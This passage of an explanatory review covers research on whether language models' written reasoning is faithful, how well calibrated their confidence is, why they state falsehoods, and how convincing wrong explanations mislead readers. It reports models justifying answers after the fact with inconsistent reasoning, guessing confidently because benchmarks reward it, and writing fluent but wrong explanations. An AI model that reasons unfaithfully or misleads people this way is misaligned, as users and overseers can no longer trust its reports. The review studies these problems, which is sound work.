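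The researchers conclude that prolonged training on written reasoning may make a model's reasoning less faithful. This presumably applies only when the reasoning noise is above the critical level. Chance also affected the phases. When the researchers generated new training sets with the same noise levels, the timing of the phases changed, and sometimes the model finished in a different phase.

Training for longer had the opposite effect on error-free data. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained a larger transformer on tasks such as deciding which of three people is tallest, with a trace that lists their heights before the answer. They measured the gap between the share of responses with a right answer and the share in which both the answer and the trace were right. The gap was near zero early on, because the model could get neither right. It widened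 as the model found shortcuts to the answer, and later closed.

The two results fit together if longer training moves a model towards whatever predicts its data best, which includes producing correct traces when the data is clean and ignoring the steps when they are noisy. However, Pengmei and colleagues' gap measures consistency, so it doesn't show that their models used the traces they eventually got right. When the researchers looked inside models trained on the comparison and sorting tasks, they found no clear causal link between particular tokens and the answer.

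### Misconceptions may not have this effect

The noise in Wang and colleagues' experiments is random, whereas forum misconceptions are often coherent. The corrupted steps also always come before a correct answer, so the closest forum equivalent is a reply with a slip that doesn't affect the later steps. Such slips hardly hurt accuracy, and Havrilla and Iyer's explanation was that a model can learn to ignore the wrong numbers. If so, these errors may harm faithfulness the most even though they harm accuracy the least, because a model that learns to ignore wrong numbers in a trace may also ignore the right ones.

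A reply that averages the two speeds is different, because its false premise is a good predictor of the number that follows. On a forum where some replies say 40 and others say 45, a model needs that premise to predict which one a reply will give. Training on such replies might well produce reasoning traces that are invalid but faithful.

By this reasoning, the mistaken explanations to worry about are those that give a bad argument for a right answer. A forum poster would write one by looking up the answer and then improvising an explanation. Chandra and colleagues' small sample of model-written solutions suggests these may not be rare, but nobody has counted them on forums.

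Coherent errors could also make written reasoning faithful in one sense but not the other. Suppose every written product were too high by one, so that the line read 2 × 9 − 19 → 19 − 19 → 96. The step would still predict the answer, because a model could learn to subtract one more. Editing the step would change the model's answer, so the reasoning would pass the intervention test, but a reader who followed the step literally would get 0. Wang and colleagues did not test errors like this, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to web text, where questions vary widely in difficulty. If simplicity bias is the right explanation, models are mainly at risk of skipping the written steps on questions easy enough to answer without them.

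### Valid training traces don't guarantee valid output

A model can also write bad traces after seeing only good ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and the task is to count the organs in a salt marsh. Because a program wrote the problem, another program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly.

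The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and every training trace was valid. The table shows results for problems that needed 15 or more.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Training for twice as long barely changed this share (29%). Just over half of these invalid traces contained no formal or arithmetic mistake, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the error.

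An invalid trace can still be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. In most of the invalid traces that reached the right answer, the model used the wrong quantity, but the mistake didn't change the answer. Of 377 such traces on the hardest problems, 234 used a quantity that happened to have the same value as the right one or gave the same result, and in 119 a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In one example, the model was supposed to add 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added 7 to the number of its cells, and both numbers were 0. The model may have done exactly what it wrote, in which case the trace is faithful.

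The 31.6% is also a share of correct answers only, so it over-represents errors that happen to do no harm. On the same problems, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A trace's validity is therefore still a good guide to whether to trust the answer, provided that someone can check the trace against the problem. However, the result undermines the inference that a correct answer came from a sound trace.

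### Traces about the wrong problem

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on bad traces. In one experiment, they paired each problem and its correct answer with a trace from a different problem. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace. When told that a bass has 11 bones and a shark has the same number, and asked how many the shark has, it wrote three sentences about the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, then correctly answered 11.

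This model answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but most of them were short. It got nearly every problem with up to four operations right, but only 20% of those with 15. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, it scored about 17%, little better than the 15% or so that a model would get by always answering 0.

The model trained on irrelevant traces reached 82%, but a model trained to give the answer with no trace reached 88%. The irrelevant traces seem to have been useless, and the model trained on them must have got its answers some other way. This is the clearest case of a trace that doesn't account for the answer, but it took training data far stranger than a forum, where mistaken rationales at least concern the question they are supposed to answer.

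Scrambling part of each trace gave a different result. The researchers shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of the sentences in each training trace, which affected about 21% of the tokens because they scrambled whole sentences. The model learned to write an unreadable block followed by normal sentences, so none of its traces passed the check. It still solved 98.5% of the problems with 15 operations and 60.1% of those with 23, about the same as the model trained on clean traces.

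Scrambling 30% of the sentences lowered the score on 15-operation problems to 75%, but the model with no trace scored only 25%, so the traces helped even though none of them was valid. This is not very surprising, because the scrambled block still contained the relevant names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact. With every sentence scrambled, the model did worse than with no trace.

Puduppully and colleagues measured whether traces were valid, but did not test whether they faithfully recorded the computation behind the answer. A model that produces an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally. Their models are also small and trained on synthetic problems, so they say researchers need to test frontier models directly instead of extrapolating from these results.

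### Commercial models sometimes justify answers after the fact

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from larger models. Earlier studies often planted a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the trace mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues instead asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions without planted cues, ten times each. The pairs had the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and the researchers looked for models that tended to give the same answer to both.

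When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered correctly that it is not, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, with the reasoning that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each reasoning trace might look plausible on its own, but they can't both describe how the model decides such questions.

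Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All of these models are now old, and the rates vary too much to support a guess about current ones. They also estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, which makes the lower rates hard to interpret.

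Web text could contribute to this pattern. If a model has learned two release dates for a film from conflicting pages, the order of the question might affect which date it recalls, and each trace would then faithfully report the date the model used. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts but the same argument. Arcuschin and colleagues still favour after-the-fact justification as the explanation, because the facts changed in ways that suited the model's general lean, and because the models' internal activity partly revealed that lean before the reasoning began. Differences in recall can't explain another 18% of pairs, in which the model used the same facts and changed only its argument.

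Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been through pretraining, showed this kind of unfaithfulness at a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had further training. So later training isn't necessary for the problem to appear. But this is a single comparison between two releases, and it doesn't show which pretraining text might be responsible. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the role of training data to future work.

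Models sometimes reached the right answer through a clearly illogical step when tested on 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested one set of numbers, found that it didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every other possibility. When shown the same step in a separate conversation, it identified the step as invalid. People write proofs like this too, but nobody has checked whether models learn to do this from them.

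### Reinforcement learning is a better-supported cause

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems in subjects from mathematics to law. They inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. For the car, the argument might be that both speeds count equally, so the average is 45. Suppose the model answers 40 without the inserted argument. It counts as faithful if it follows the argument to 45. It counts as unfaithful if it goes back to 40 without identifying the mistake, or if it was already inconsistent before the argument was inserted. The test also requires either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer to change, so a model that rejects the argument at once and stays at 40 throughout counts as unfaithful, even if it explains what is wrong.

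By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. An unfaithful output can still be right, because a model that corrects a planted mistake, silently or openly, gives the user the correct answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier version of the test, saying that giving the correct answer is perhaps the preferred behaviour even though it makes the reasoning unfaithful. The models were faithful least often in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%), where there is usually one right answer, and most often on legal questions (70%).

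A comparison of versions of the same model is more useful for finding causes. Reinforcement learning here means rewarding a model for responses that reach the right answer in the right format, usually without checking the steps. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs.

| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
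| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Mistakes in web text can't explain the drop, since all versions within a family share essentially the same pretraining. They could still have contributed to the third or more of outputs that were unfaithful before any later training, but Han and colleagues did not test this by varying the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain the drop either, because on its own it made almost no difference to MiMo-7B.

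A similar decline appeared in models that process images as well as text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the share of responses whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer often fell during reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model only when its reasoning also supported the answer helped keep the two consistent, but in some training runs the model then came to rely on shortcuts.

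Training data can cause after-the-fact reasoning even if it contains no mistakes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately produced a model that reasons this way by fine-tuning it on ordinary traces paired with prompts that gave away the answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. Many explanations on the web are written in a similar way, since people who answer questions on forums often know the answer before they start to explain it. If this matters in pretraining, removing the wrong explanations would not solve the problem.

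### Faithfulness tests work worst on wrong answers

Some tests of faithfulness mostly measure whether a model reached its answer before it finished writing out its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that cuts a reasoning trace short and checks whether the model already gives the same answer. If it does, the rest of the trace probably came after the conclusion. According to the paper, a trace written after the conclusion may still be faithful, since it may correctly describe how the model got there.

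A version of the test that needs less computation compares a model's answers with and without a trace and counts how often they match. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) corrected this count for models that favour a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. The corrected score had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). More capable models looked less faithful, perhaps because they often don't need a trace to find the answer. On this measure, a model that became less accurate after training on mistaken rationales might appear more faithful than before.

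*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic tests with human judgements of which traces were unfaithful. Of the traces that people marked as unfaithful, 69% led to wrong answers, and on wrong answers none of the purpose-built measures did detectably better than chance. A language model asked to judge the traces did somewhat better. Given one unfaithful and one faithful trace, it would rank them correctly about 68% of the time when the answers were wrong, compared with 83% when they were right. An experiment on common misconceptions would therefore have to rely on editing the steps, or on problems that a program can check, because the usual measures are weakest on the wrong answers that misconceptions produce.

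## Does it make a model confident when it is wrong?

A model's confidence might reveal a mistake that its written reasoning doesn't. A model that wrongly gives 45 km/h as the car's average speed does less harm if it also signals that it is unsure. Whether it does so probably depends on the mistakes in its training text. A model that imitates people ends up visibly unsure when their errors are scattered, but confident and wrong when they share a misconception. This follows from how the training loss works, and results from small models trained from scratch partly support it. Nobody seems to have tested it in a large model, and the experiments that measured confidence after training were not designed to use mistaken explanations.

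### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(Y' = Y \mid P' = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where *Y′* is the model's answer, *Y* is the right answer and *P′* is the model's confidence. With a limited number of answers, nobody can check this at every value of *p*. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

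$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, and the last part is the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. The table shows this calculation for 100 imaginary answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
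| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to 13 points, so the ECE is 0.13. The model's average confidence (81%) exceeds its accuracy (70%) by only 11 points, because its slight underconfidence in the first row offsets some of its overconfidence elsewhere. The ECE is higher because it adds the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction.

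Good calibration doesn't require knowing much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

A low ECE can also hide overconfidence in misconceptions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence. Ten repeat popular misconceptions and are wrong, while 70 of the other 90 are right. Because 70% of the answers are right overall, they add nothing to the ECE, even though the model is badly overconfident on the ten.

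### Calibrated to the forum

Suppose that 70 of 100 forum replies to the car question give 45 as the answer and 30 give 40. Next-token loss is lowest when a model matches these frequencies, so a model that fits the replies perfectly gives 45 a probability of 0.7. This model is perfectly calibrated for predicting the next reply. But when 45 is taken as its answer to the question, the model is 70% confident and always wrong, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7.

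In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain more generally why this training produces calibrated models. They take all the texts that a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the group's share of the model's output with its share of the training text. If the two shares differed, scaling the group's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. This calibration is to the training text, whether or not that text is true.

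A model calibrated to its training data can still be calibrated to the truth if, among questions on which 70% of replies agree, the majority is right about 70% of the time. Something like this apparently holds for exam questions, because an OpenAI chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining. On questions where a misconception is common, the majority is right less often than the level of agreement would suggest.

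Now suppose the 70 wrong replies are slips, spread evenly over 35 different numbers. The table compares models that reproduce each set of replies exactly.

| | Shared misconception | Scattered slips |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 45 (wrong) | 40 (right) |
| Its probability | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that two sampled answers agree | 58% | 10% |
| Share of agreeing pairs that are right | 16% | 87% |

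A model is visibly uncertain, and even underconfident in its best answer, when the mistakes in its training data are scattered, but it shows little uncertainty when many explanations share the same misconception.

The last two rows matter because a common way to catch errors is to ask a model the same question twice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version in which a model answered twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 30% to 20% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 37% to 34% for Claude.

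The check suits obscure dates and names, because a model that doesn't know the answer is likely to guess differently each time. But for the shared misconception in the example, it would raise the share of wrong answers from 70% without the check to 84% among the answers that pass.

Real models don't copy frequencies so exactly. Krestnikov's largest models in the main experiment came close when the errors followed a shared rule, but somewhat favoured the correct solution when the errors were random. This roughly matches the pattern in the table, but the models were far too small for us to infer much about a chatbot.

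### Why models invent facts even from perfect data

The best-known theory of confident errors concerns a cause other than mistaken explanations in the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The proof covers arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

If a fifth of facts like people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, then about a fifth of such facts in new text of the same kind will not appear in the training text at all, according to an old statistical result that builds on work by Alan Turing. A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to statements it hasn't seen, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, because false candidates vastly outnumber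 true ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays).

Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{false facts} \;\ge\; \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The left side is the rate at which the model generates false facts, the first term on the right is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The bound also assumes that all unseen candidates are, on average, equally likely to be true.

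Kalai and colleagues extended this to questions with prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They then test the classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. The result is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid?}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

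where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err with the subscript is the classifier's error rate, *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and wrong texts, and δ is the miscalibration. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will therefore generate errors, unless it is poorly calibrated. It can escape by giving up calibration. A system that looked up answers in a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would invent nothing.

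Neither result covers the average-speed mistake. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule. Both proofs also assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of false answers and expect flawed data to raise error rates. But they don't analyze this formally, so the theorems don't prove that bad forum posts make models overconfident.

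In the original framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on a forum where people answer 45 isn't hallucinating, in this sense, when it answers 45. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They found that hallucination depends instead on innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. With high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, and more data alone doesn't prevent this. A model that never innovated would not hallucinate by their definition, but it could still repeat every misconception in its training data.

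### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of the questions wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

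They propose telling the model that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With confidence *p*, answering then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model that is 70% sure of 45 should abstain. But if 95 of the 100 replies had said 45, the same model would answer and be wrong. A penalty can bring out doubt that a model already has, and a widely shared misconception leaves it with very little.

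In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the SimpleQA questions and told them the scoring rule. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering at all. This is strong evidence that those models were overconfident, but it doesn't show why. The questions are mostly about obscure facts, where missing knowledge is a more likely cause than popular misconceptions.

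*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a critical reply, argues that a model never chooses between guessing and abstaining, because it only computes the next token, and that incentives change only the style of what it generates. This seems wrong, or at least beside the point. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the four models in the SimpleQA test produced such answers more often as the stated penalty rose.

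*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the better criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes without separating them by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats the two causes as cumulative, with flawed data guaranteeing some errors and grading adding more. For misconceptions, the data alone could cause most of the errors, since a model needs no reward for guessing if it already gives the wrong answer a high probability.

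Later training also makes it hard to predict a chatbot's answers from its training data. According to Kalai and colleagues, this training reduces some common misconceptions. But the chart of GPT-4's exam answers also shows that reinforcement learning made the model less well calibrated. If 70% of the answers on a forum make the same mistake, a chatbot trained on them may therefore repeat it with nearly 100% confidence, or it may answer correctly.

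### What training on rationales does to confidence

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration after training on explanations. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with only the answers and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, with 20,000 examples per task. To measure confidence, they sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one.

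Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics tasks, including 51 points on GSM8K's school word problems. But they lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. On the task of judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9 points, or by 5 with tuned training settings. Replacing the rationales with blank filler of the same length removed the harm in the tasks where this was tested, so the content of the rationales seems to have caused it.

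Calibration improved more often. Training with rationales reduced the ECE on 12 tasks compared with training on answers alone. The table shows the five tasks that improved most, and its first column gives the original model's ECE when it also wrote rationales.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After answers only | After rationales and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
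| ASDiv | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |

Training on bare answers made the model badly overconfident, and training on rationales mostly avoided that. Zhu and colleagues suggest that once a model gets its training answers right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident in them. A model trained on rationales must also predict a long text, which limits how much it can lower the loss this way.

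They also found that tasks with larger gains in accuracy had larger gains in calibration (a correlation of 0.97), and they attribute both gains to the difficulty of the task. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, though. A model that gives the same answer in nearly all ten attempts has an ECE close to its error rate, so making it more accurate automatically makes it look better calibrated.

The experiment provides little evidence about mistaken rationales, because the team kept only those that led to the right answer. If the team's explanation is correct, wrong rationales might also limit overconfidence, since they are just as long. But a model that had learned to average the two speeds could well answer 45 in all ten attempts. Its confidence by this measure would then be 100%, however much reasoning came before each answer.

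### Hesitant words without doubt

Readers mostly judge a model's confidence by its wording, which can differ from the probabilities inside it. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two. Another model scored how decisive each step of a trace sounds, from 0 to 1. The team estimated internal confidence in up to three ways, based on token probabilities, on the model's hidden activity, and on whether it writes a consistent step when it tries again. For each step *s*, the match is

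$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

where *D* is how decisive the step sounds and *C* is the internal confidence. The overall score averages this match across the range of confidence that the model uses.

The study compared two ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to see what reasoning training does. The table gives the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated mainly from hidden activity.

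| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-trained | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-trained | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

After the training, the models questioned and corrected themselves much more, but their internal confidence rose slightly. The match between expressed doubt and internal confidence also fell on competition mathematics, and when the team measured confidence with token probabilities instead. Models may learn such hesitation as part of the format. For example, a model that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled steps wrote "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider.

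Distillation changes how sure a model sounds, but not in a consistent direction. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sounded more decisive than its teacher and had higher internal confidence, although the teacher was more accurate. Gani and colleagues conclude that distillation distorts the way a model expresses confidence. But the match between words and internal confidence was closer in the student than in the teacher on one test (0.785 against 0.736) and about equal on another. It was also much closer than in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base (0.546 on the first test). The Llama and Qwen2.5 models in the table also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, but for them the match got worse.

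None of these scores measures whether the model is more confident when it is right, but comparing them with accuracy gives some indication. The distilled model answered 76% of legal questions correctly, with a decisiveness score of 0.666. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it answered 6% correctly and scored slightly higher on decisiveness, at 0.680. A reader could hardly have told from the tone which set of answers was mostly wrong, although decisiveness is averaged over all the steps, many of which may be correct even when the final answer is wrong.

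The absolute scores should be read with some caution. One estimate of internal confidence is a raw score divided by eight and capped at 1, and a different divisor would change the match. The estimates also differ for the same traces. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated attempts.

### Does the tone come from forums?

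An older experiment suggests that models learn what usually appears alongside confident phrases. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, gave GPT-3 trivia questions and began its answer with one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". Accuracy averaged 40% after expressions of certainty and 47% after expressions of doubt. It was lowest after phrases that presupposed the answer was true. GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly after "We realize it's", but named all of them correctly after many other phrases.

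The researchers looked for an explanation in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who answered often hedged out of politeness. A model that learned this pattern might treat "I'm sure" as a sign that the writer doesn't know the answer.

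This is only a correlation, since Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on text with the phrases changed. The effect was also smaller in GPT-4, which scored 79% after strong expressions of certainty and 82% after hedges. Every model they tested is now obsolete. The later fine-tuning results from Gani and colleagues are better evidence that tone comes from training text, because they could compare a model with and without the training. But the traces they trained on were long solutions by another model, and forum posts may have a different effect.

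If models do learn their tone from forums, it matters how confidently people write there, as well as whether they are right. Someone who averages the car's two speeds has no reason to hedge, while someone who knows the right method may write "I think you need the total time" to be polite. A model trained on both could learn to sound surer of the wrong answer, 45, than of the right one, 40. Nobody seems to have isolated this effect by training models on confident and hesitant versions of the same wrong explanations. Krestnikov's experiments varied whether the errors followed a shared rule, but not how sure the solutions sounded.

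## Do models learn to make wrong answers convincing?

A confident tone does more harm when the explanation is convincing too. There is good evidence that wrong explanations mislead readers and that models write such explanations without being asked. It is much less clear that models learn to do this from mistaken explanations in their pretraining data, because training on human approval could have the same effect.

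### Programmers who missed ChatGPT's mistakes

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The most common problem was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Its code had correct syntax 98% of the time, so a wrong answer rarely looked wrong at a glance.

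The model was GPT-3.5, and the questions came from a March 2023 copy of the site. Models have since become so much better at programming that the 52% figure is only of historical interest. The results on how people read the answers are probably less outdated.

Kabir and colleagues gave 12 programmers, mostly students, 20 minutes each to judge a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to each of up to eight questions. The participants could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven put this down to ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between knowing a topic and catching the errors.

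The participants still preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct (4.4 out of 5, against 3.2), so fluent writing was not enough to make them prefer ChatGPT overall. When they did prefer ChatGPT, its answer was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so people who ignored correctness would have chosen a wrong answer about 63% of the time. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the 77% is based on roughly 20 choices, and the difference could easily be chance. At most, the result suggests that being right did little to make people prefer ChatGPT.

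Some participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured style. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." A comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers found that ChatGPT wrote more formally than people did and warned less about the risks of a solution.

### Worse than no explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison missing from Kabir and colleagues' study, between people who saw an explanation and people who didn't. The researchers asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to make them hard to check. One group saw only the claims, while the others also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. GPT-3.5 was given the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how accurate the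 people in each group were.

| What readers saw | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Readers given a wrong explanation did worse than those given no help. Overall, though, those who read the explanation did as well as those who read the passages (74% against 73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. They would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict, since they rejected some correct explanations as well as some wrong ones.

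Showing readers both sides made them less credulous. But if GPT-3.5 is right 78% of the time, the figures in the last row give an overall accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than with a single explanation. A two-sided format is more useful when the model is often wrong.

Nobody told GPT-3.5 to mislead the readers who saw a single explanation. When these readers caught its mistakes, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. If the model had written more consistently, its mistakes would have been harder to catch, even if it made just as many.

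### How much does the explanation itself matter?

People might trust an AI system's verdict and ignore its reasons. To separate the effects of the two, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people true and false news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

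A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. The verdict therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the total increase.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly due to people's initial ratings. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The team did not preregister this comparison either.

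Their result on logic is more useful for thinking about forum misconceptions. Some of the deceptive explanations would have justified the verdict if true, while others would not have. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was illogical in this second way. "Both speeds count equally, so the average is 45" is the more dangerous kind, because the conclusion follows from the false premise.

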